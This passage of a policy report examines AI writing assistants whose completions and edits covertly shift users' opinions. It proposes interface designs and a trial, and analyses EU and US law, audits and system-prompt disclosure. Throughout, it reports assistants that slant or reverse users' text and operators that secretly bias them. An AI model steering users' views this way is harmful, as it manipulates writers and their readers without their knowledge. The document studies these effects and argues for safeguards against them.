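Asking for a suggestion might also make a writer less critical of it. *Towards Cognitive Process-Aware Proactive Writing Support* (2026) found that participants felt no less ownership of their writing when a system offered suggestions unasked, possibly because they often couldn't tell those suggestions from the ones they had requested. The paper also suggests that people discard a suggestion more easily when they made no effort to get it. A request button could therefore mean that writers see fewer suggestions but are influenced more by each one.

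A stricter version makes the writer do something with a suggestion before the assistant inserts any text. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) proposes several such interfaces, but reports only informal evaluation of them and acknowledges that the interfaces might still influence opinions.

Holding back suggestions until **after a first draft** has better support, though from a different kind of task. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026), 393 people read conflicting documents and wrote an essay justifying a decision. They could use a chatbot during the first third of the task, during the last third, throughout or not at all. Given 30 minutes, those who started without the chatbot wrote better essays than those who had it from the beginning, but given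 10 minutes, they wrote worse ones.

Delayed help might therefore suit someone with time to spare for a letter to a newspaper but hinder someone answering an email before a meeting. Zhi and colleagues scored essays mainly on the arguments people used, so their results don't show whether starting alone protects writers' opinions. It might, because a draft commits the writer to a position before the assistant can suggest another. But an assistant can still distort a finished draft, as Röttger and colleagues found when models rewrote complete paragraphs.

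The remaining proposal is to show **opposing continuations side by side**. After "In my view", the writer would see one sentence against the death penalty and one in favour, much as Smart Reply included a "no" beside its two most likely answers. Some indirect evidence suggests that seeing both sides helps. *ArguMentor* (Pitre and Luther, 2024) gave readers of opinion articles a tool that supplied counter-arguments, and participants could produce more arguments and counter-arguments after using it.

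Pairs of suggestions take longer to read. Earlier research cited in *From Use to Oversight* found that several parallel suggestions can help people generate ideas but may tire them. Someone also has to decide which questions should get two answers, since offering continuations on both sides of whether vaccines cause autism would mislead the writer about the evidence. A biased operator could also show two suggestions but pair its preferred argument with a weak one.

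Bhat and colleagues suggest combining these ideas. The assistant would put text at the cursor only when the writer's direction was already clear. Ideas that might change her position would appear in a sidebar, where she could compare several at once.

### A trial to compare the proposals

One experiment could compare the three main proposals with ordinary completions. Researchers would record people's attitudes to several issues a month before the writing task, then randomly assign each person an issue, a side for the assistant to favour, and one of five arms.

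| Arm | What the writer sees |
|---|---|
| Automatic | A completion favouring the assigned side whenever she pauses |
| On request | The same kind of completion, but only when she presses a key |
| After a draft | Nothing until she has written 100 words, then automatic completions |
| Opposing pair | Two completions at each pause, with the assigned side first |
| Alone | No suggestions |

The same biased model would write both completions in the opposing pair, as it probably would in a real product. If its completions for the other side were weak, the trial would show that. Half of the people in each arm would have 10 minutes and half would have 30, because the value of starting alone seems to depend on how much time people have.

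The main outcome would be how far attitudes moved towards the assigned side, measured straight after the task and again a month later. Suppose that assistants with opposite biases again leave people about 0.41 standard deviations apart, that people's earlier and later attitudes have a correlation of 0.7, and that the researchers compare each of the three new designs with automatic completions. To have an 80% chance of detecting a design that halves the gap, each arm with an assistant would need

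$$n \approx \left(\frac{3.24 \times \sqrt{8} \times \sqrt{1-0.7^2}}{0.205}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ people.}$$

The factor of 3.24 accounts for three comparisons. Including another 500 people writing alone, the trial would need about 4,500 people. That sample would also be roughly large enough to distinguish a design that eliminates the shift from one that halves it, but not to rank two designs that both work well.

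For each design, the researchers should also measure how long people took, how demanding they found the task, and whether they would keep using the assistant. They could decide in advance that a successful design must at least halve the attitude shift while reducing the share of people who would keep using it by no more than 10 percentage points, similar to the fall in preference that the reward models caused. Separate readers would estimate each writer's position from her text, and the researchers would compare these estimates with the attitude she had reported a month earlier.

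Two further measurements would help explain the result. One is how many completions each person saw. A smaller shift in the on-request arm might simply be due to fewer suggestions, in which case someone who asked often would have little protection. The other is how widely individual changes varied in the opposing-pair arm, because an average of zero could mean that people kept their views or that half moved one way and half the other.

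## What the law prohibits, requires and leaves open

Writers were less keen on the more faithful assistant that Röttger and colleagues built, so companies have little commercial reason to offer one unless the law requires it. Tsirtsis and colleagues argue that EU law doesn't require it, and that the slanted edits they found, while problematic, are "still legal". The University of Oxford's announcement of their study, *AI tools that can steer public opinion fall outside current regulation*, makes the same claim. This is largely right for unintended bias, but an operator that secretly takes payment to shape its assistant's suggestions probably breaks EU law, and one that secretly biases its assistant on purpose may break consumer law.

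### The rules in force in December 2026

The EU's main law on AI, the AI Act, entered into force in August 2024. Its duties take effect in stages, and most of the parts relevant to writing assistants now apply. Tsirtsis and colleagues wrongly describe the Act as "not yet in force".

The EU amended the act in July 2026. The amending regulation, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), leaves the ban on manipulation unchanged. It adds bans on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. It also postpones the duties on high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

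| Part of the AI Act | What it covers | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(a) | Harmful manipulation | 2 February 2025 |
| Articles 53 and 55 | General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 for new models |
| Article 50 | Notices, marks and labels for AI content | 2 August 2026 |
| Article 50(2), for systems already on the market by then | Machine-readable marks | 2 December 2026 |
| Annex III, point 8(b) | Systems intended to influence votes | 2 December 2027 |

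### The ban on harmful manipulation

Article 5(1)(a) prohibits an AI system only if it meets all of the following conditions. The system must use a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique. The technique must materially distort someone's behaviour by impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she would not otherwise have made. The distortion must cause significant harm to her or others, or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Because the penalties are severe, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) tell authorities to interpret the ban narrowly, though the guidelines don't bind the courts.

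The death penalty completion can serve as a test in three versions, where the bias is accidental, the operator secretly ordered it, or a campaign group secretly paid for it.

An authority could probably establish a manipulative **technique** if the operator ordered the bias or sold it. The completion fits "purposefully manipulative" better than "subliminal", because the writer can read every word, whereas the guidelines' examples of subliminal techniques include images that flash past too quickly to notice. Purposefully manipulative techniques are designed to influence people in a way that undermines their autonomy, including when people know about the attempt but can't resist it. A warning beside the text box would therefore not automatically protect the operator, which matters because warnings have done little in experiments. The European Commission describes lawful persuasion as open about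 the system's objectives. This operator kept those secret, which would weaken a defence that it was only persuading people with a real legal argument.

An accidental bias is less likely to fall under the ban. The ban can apply even if nobody intended manipulation, and the guidelines extend it to systems that pick up manipulative techniques from their training data or from human feedback. It might cover an assistant that had learned to make one-sided suggestions because people accepted them more often, but probably not one that opposed the death penalty only because most of its training texts did. The guidelines exclude manipulative behaviour that is "merely incidental", as long as the provider has taken precautions against any likely significant harm.

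The condition about **distorted behaviour and an impaired decision** is harder to apply. Accepting a suggested sentence and sending the essay are decisions, but moving half a point towards opposing the death penalty isn't. The guidelines also mention effects on how people form opinions. Under them, an informed decision requires understanding how the AI system might affect one's behaviour, which few participants in the experiments on biased completions did. An authority would need only evidence of a likely effect on the average person in the affected group, not proof that a particular writer had changed her mind. It could cite the experiments by Jakesch and Williams-Ceci, but it might decide that a half-point shift of unknown duration was too small to count as material.

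A political completion almost certainly does not meet the condition of **significant harm**. The guidelines list physical, psychological, financial and economic harm, and a changed opinion about executions is none of these. Under the guidelines, harm to society can make individual harms worse and the number of people affected matters, but the effects on individuals must always be material and significant. A bias that barely affected each voter but was enough to decide an election would therefore seem to fall outside the ban.

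Other kinds of writing could meet the harm condition. A lender might pay an assistant to steer people in debt towards expensive loans as they wrote to their banks, or an assistant might encourage self-harm when someone described suicidal thoughts. Harm to a third party also counts, so an assistant that caused job candidates to lose work could qualify, although the $314 difference in John's average salary offer probably wouldn't.

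Article 5(1)(b) separately bans systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to a person's age, disability, or social or economic situation. It doesn't require proof that the person's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. An operator might insert paid phrases into a communication device, knowing that its disabled users would need minutes to type an alternative. That would come close to exploitation, but this ban also requires significant harm.

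None of the four philosophical accounts of manipulation discussed earlier has such a requirement, so an operator could manipulate its users according to all four without breaking the AI Act's ban.

### Notices, marks and labels

Article 50 applies whether or not anyone is harmed, but it concerns whether text comes from AI, not which side the text takes. Its first rule requires companies to ensure that people know when they are interacting with an AI system. The European Commission's 2026 guidelines place text auto-completion outside this rule because it doesn't interact directly with people. The rule may cover a rewriting tool that takes requests in a chat window, but the notice would tell the user only that she was dealing with AI, which she probably already knew.

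The second rule requires companies to mark AI-generated text in a way that software can detect. The guidelines exempt very short outputs such as single words, so ordinary word prediction needs no mark. They don't exempt completions of a sentence or more, and text that mixes human and AI writing can count as AI-generated, so a 24-word completion probably needs a mark. Compliance may be difficult because a text watermark usually makes the model choose certain words slightly more often, and 24 words are too few for that pattern to show reliably. The rule applies only as far as marking is technically feasible.

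Standard editing is exempt from marking, and so are edits that don't substantially change the text or its meaning. The European Commission gives grammar correction, minor stylistic polishing and translation as examples. Summaries need a mark, as does paraphrasing that changes a text's style, structure and meaning.

The exemption depends on what an edit does, not on what the user asked for. When a model that was supposed to correct a student's grammar reversed the claim about self-driving cars, it went beyond standard editing. But a company can mark such an edit only if its software detects that the meaning has changed, and if the software could do that reliably, the company could prevent the error.

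The guidelines also exempt assistive technology that "only transforms authentic human input", including AAC devices. This spares disabled people from having everything they say flagged as artificial. The exemption may not cover a whole phrase that a device predicts from a few letters, since some of the content then comes from the device.

Another rule requires organisations and professionals to label AI-generated text that they publish to inform the public on matters of public interest. Opinions count as information, so a campaign group might have to label an AI-written article about the death penalty. The rule doesn't apply to someone writing to a newspaper in a private capacity. The newspaper can also avoid the label if someone with relevant knowledge reviews the substance, including the facts, and the publisher takes editorial responsibility. A spell-check isn't enough, and substantial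 AI rewriting after the review cancels the exemption. Nobody has to check that the text still matches its writer's views.

Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that social networks will often have to label text under this rule, and the guidelines support that view. A company that only hosts other people's text has no duty to label it. The guidelines also exempt a chatbot's news summary that only the person who requested it can see, and Grok's explanations of posts on X seem similar.

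### General-purpose models and elections

Under Article 53, companies that make general-purpose AI models must document how they trained and tested them and explain the models' limitations to businesses that build on them. Tsirtsis and colleagues point out that it is unclear whether these duties include testing if a model pushes texts towards one side.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires makers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce "systemic risks", which Article 3 defines to include foreseeable harm to fundamental rights or to society as a whole. Tsirtsis and colleagues think a slant in users' texts is unlikely to count, because the risks that the act mentions include illegal, false or discriminatory content. Their reading is too narrow, because those examples come from the act's preamble rather than the definition. The Commission's voluntary code of practice for these models,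 published in July 2025, also lists harmful manipulation among the risks that companies should assess, including influencing large populations in ways people can't reasonably detect.

The bigger problem is that Article 55 generally applies only to models trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Gemma 3 12B, one of the models whose edits leaned to one side, has about 12 billion parameters, and Google trained it on about 12 trillion tokens. By the usual approximation, the training took

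$$6 \times (12 \times 10^{9}) \times (12 \times 10^{12}) \approx 8.6 \times 10^{23} \text{ operations,}$$

or about a twelfth of the threshold. The act also defines systemic risks as specific to the capabilities of the most powerful models, and a slant that much smaller models share may not qualify. Both articles apply to the company that made the model, so they may not cover a secret instruction that another company adds.

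The AI Act classes systems as high-risk if their makers intend them to influence elections or how people vote. Tsirtsis and colleagues accept that ordinary writing tools have no such purpose, but suggest that the act could apply if research showed they affected votes. That is doubtful because the act defines a system's intended purpose by what its maker says in instructions, marketing and technical documents. The European Commission notes that a manipulative aim is usually not part of the purpose for which a company offers its system. An operator that secretly biased its assistant before an election could probably avoid the high-risk category by calling the product a writing tool.

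### Platforms and consumers

Article 25 of the EU's Digital Services Act prohibits online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million, partly because it found the design of the site's blue checkmarks deceptive. Article 25 might also apply to a sponsored completion that looks like an ordinary prediction. It is less clear that it applies to the opinion a suggestion expresses, because that is content rather than design. The article covers only services that publish users' content, such as X and LinkedIn, and not email, word processors or phone keyboards.

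Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also assess and reduce systemic risks, undergo independent audits and give approved researchers access to data. Tsirtsis and colleagues doubt that judges would treat slanted edits as a systemic risk, because nobody has shown that they affect voters and the edited posts needn't be false. But the act covers "actual or foreseeable" effects on public debate and elections, so a platform can't wait for proof. The European Commission describes these effects as arising "including through disinformation", which implies that true content can cause them too. A very large platform might therefore have to check its editing tool for bias, although it is unclear how much it would have to do about a small bias. Tsirtsis and colleagues also have reason to doubt enforcement, since technology companies openly oppose the act and have abandoned voluntary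 commitments on fact-checking and researchers' access to data.

Consumer law may be the best way to challenge a bias secretly built into a writing assistant. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive prohibits companies from misleading consumers, whether or not the harm is significant. If a hotel chain secretly paid for an assistant to suggest its name when people wrote to friends about holidays, that would be a fairly clear case of hidden advertising. A political bias is harder to challenge because the directive protects consumers' decisions about products, not their opinions. But the assistant is itself a product, and a user who believes that it predicts what she was about to say might stop using it if she learned that it was set to oppose the death penalty. A court would have to accept that failing to disclose the bias could affect an ordinary consumer's choice to use the assistant.

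Advertising law offers more protection when a campaign group pays for the bias. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to identify advertisements and who paid for them, and its definition of an advertisement includes non-commercial messages. A separate regulation on political advertising, which has applied since October 2025, requires the sponsor to be named in paid messages designed to influence votes or legislation. An operator could put this information beside the completion, but it would disappear once the writer accepted the text, and her readers would then see the advertisement as her own opinion.

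| Rule | Accidental bias | Secretly ordered bias | Secretly paid bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act's ban on manipulation | Probably not a breach | Breach only if significant harm is likely | Breach only if significant harm is likely |
| Risk duties on the largest platforms | May require an assessment | May require an assessment | May require an assessment |
| Consumer law | Unlikely to be a breach | Possible breach | Breach if it promotes a product, otherwise possible |
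| Advertising rules | Don't apply | Don't apply | Require the sponsor's name in many cases |

The Commission is also planning a Digital Fairness Act, which would update consumer law to deal with manipulative and addictive design and unfair personalisation. The Commission's work programme scheduled the proposal for the last quarter of 2026. The European Parliament and national governments would then have to agree on a text, so companies have no duties under the act yet. If the act protects only consumers' decisions about products, it may do little about political suggestions.

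### A German ruling on search suggestions

Germany's Federal Court of Justice ruled on automatic suggestions in May 2013, long before the current assistants. A businessman had discovered that when people typed his name into Google, autocomplete added the German words for "Scientology" and "fraud". He denied any connection with either.

Google argued that its search suggestions only reflected what other people had searched for. The court held that readers could take the suggestions to mean that a real connection existed. It also held that they were Google's own content because Google's software had produced them. If the implied connection was false, the suggestions could violate the plaintiff's personality rights. But Google didn't have to check every suggestion in advance. It became liable only if it failed to act after someone told it about a violation.

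The ruling rejects the defence that an operator cannot be responsible for the meaning of an automatic suggestion. However, it protects the person named in the suggestion but not the user who reads it, so a user whose opinion of the death penalty had shifted would have no claim under it.

Even a person whom an assistant describes unfairly might struggle to use the ruling, because the duty to act arises only after a complaint. The businessman could search for his own name on Google and see the problem, but a job candidate can't see what an assistant suggests to the manager evaluating her, so she has no way to discover what she should complain about.

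### The United States

The United States has no federal equivalent of the AI Act's ban on manipulation. The closest general rule is Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, which prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. A practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has long treated advertisements disguised as other content as deceptive, so it would have a strong case against a secretly sponsored completion that recommended a product.

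An operator that called its assistant neutral while instructing it to oppose the death penalty might be deceiving customers. The FTC would have to show that the claim of neutrality mattered to customers' decision to use the assistant. An unfairness case would be harder because it requires substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid. A changed political opinion is not the financial loss or risk to health or safety that the FTC usually looks for.

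US state laws on AI manipulation are mostly narrow. Since 2019, California has prohibited people from passing off bots as human to influence a sale or a vote. This probably doesn't cover writing assistants, because users know the assistant is software and their readers receive the text from a real person. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 prohibits AI systems intended to encourage self-harm, violence or crime, so it doesn't cover ordinary political persuasion.

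The constitutional protection of free speech also limits what governments can require. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court said that a state may not interfere with private speech to "advance its own vision of ideological balance". The case concerned how social networks select and arrange posts, but a law requiring writing assistants to be balanced would probably face the same objection. Courts have not settled whether an AI model's output counts as speech. In 2025, at an early stage of a lawsuit, a federal judge in Florida declined to accept that a chatbot's replies were protected. The question is harder for a completion, because it becomes the user's own speech if she accepts it.

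A duty to disclose payment would be easier to defend than a duty to be balanced. American courts have allowed governments to require businesses to state uncontroversial facts to prevent deception, and a sponsor's name is such a fact. A finding of bias in a model's treatment of abortion would be much more open to dispute.

### Auditing for bias

In a mandatory **audit for directional bias**, an independent body would give the assistant matched texts from both sides of a question and check whether it treated them differently. The audit could reveal a bias whatever its cause, so it would cover both the one-sided suggestions that change writers' attitudes and the small edits that might accumulate across a network.

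They needn't be large. Suppose that an assistant reverses 7.5% of posts on one side and 12.5% on the other. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, the auditor would need about

$$n \approx \frac{2.8^2\left(0.075 \times 0.925 + 0.125 \times 0.875\right)}{0.05^2} \approx 560 \text{ posts from each side.}$$

Software could process that many in an afternoon. Choosing the topics is harder, as is deciding what counts as equal treatment when some claims are false. Auditors would also have to test the finished product repeatedly, because an operator can change its instructions the day after an inspection.

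An audit of this kind would miss some harms. If an assistant made supporters and opponents of the death penalty sound more extreme by the same amount, the changes would cancel out in the average. To catch the distortion that Röttger and colleagues found, auditors would have to measure the size of the changes as well as their direction.

The July 2026 amendment removes one obstacle to such testing in the EU. It allows companies to process sensitive personal data, including political opinions, if this is strictly necessary to find and correct biases that could harm fundamental rights. But it explicitly does not require them to look for such biases.

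### Publishing system prompts

If operators had to **publish their system prompts**, users and journalists could discover many secretly ordered biases. A US executive order from July 2025 moved toward such disclosure. It requires the language models that federal agencies buy to be ideologically neutral, and it lets suppliers show that they comply by disclosing their system prompts, among other documents. The order covers only what the government buys, so it doesn't tell companies what to offer the public.

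Disclosing the prompt would not reveal a bias that came from training data. An operator could also hide a paid bias by fine-tuning the model instead of writing an instruction. A published prompt may not be the one in use, as the dispute over Grok's antisemitic posts showed. Someone would therefore need the power to inspect the system.

Even an accurate published prompt can be hard to interpret. The line that tilted Grok's explanations towards pro-life posts did not mention abortion, and only testing revealed its effect. Publishing prompts is therefore most useful alongside audits, because it helps to explain a bias that testing has found.

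### Labelling assisted text

Tsirtsis and colleagues suggest that labels on all AI-generated content might make readers more critical, though they say this needs more research. An editor could learn from a label that the confident tone of a letter may not be the writer's own, but still wouldn't know how confident the writer is. A label could also make readers distrust someone who had only asked for help with her grammar.

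Labels address harm to readers much more directly than harm to writers. A writer already knows that the assistant is AI, and telling her that it is biased doesn't seem to help. She would learn more from a sponsor's name, but her readers would benefit only if the name stayed attached to the suggested sentence after she accepted it.

### A right to freedom of thought

**Freedom of thought** is the right that most closely fits the harm to the writer. Article 10 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights and Article 18 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights both protect it. In a 2021 report to the United Nations, the special rapporteur Ahmed Shaheed proposed that this right should include freedom from impermissible alteration of one's thoughts. That could cover a secretly ordered change in the writer's attitude, even without financial or physical harm.

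It is difficult to decide which alterations are impermissible. International law allows governments to restrict what people say in some circumstances, but never what they think. If a court applied such an absolute right to every influence that people fail to notice, it would have to prohibit much advertising and probably some journalism. The Charter also binds EU institutions and national governments, not companies directly, so a user couldn't simply invoke it against an operator. It would have more practical effect if courts used it to interpret other laws, for example by treating covert influence on opinions as a serious risk under the Digital Services Act.

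Legislators could instead write a narrower rule that prohibits operators from secretly instructing or training an assistant to change its users' opinions on public questions, whether or not significant harm is likely. The rule would cover biases that someone orders or pays for, in email and word processors as well as on social networks. An operator could still offer an assistant that openly argues for one side. The rule wouldn't cover accidental biases, which is a reason to combine it with audits.
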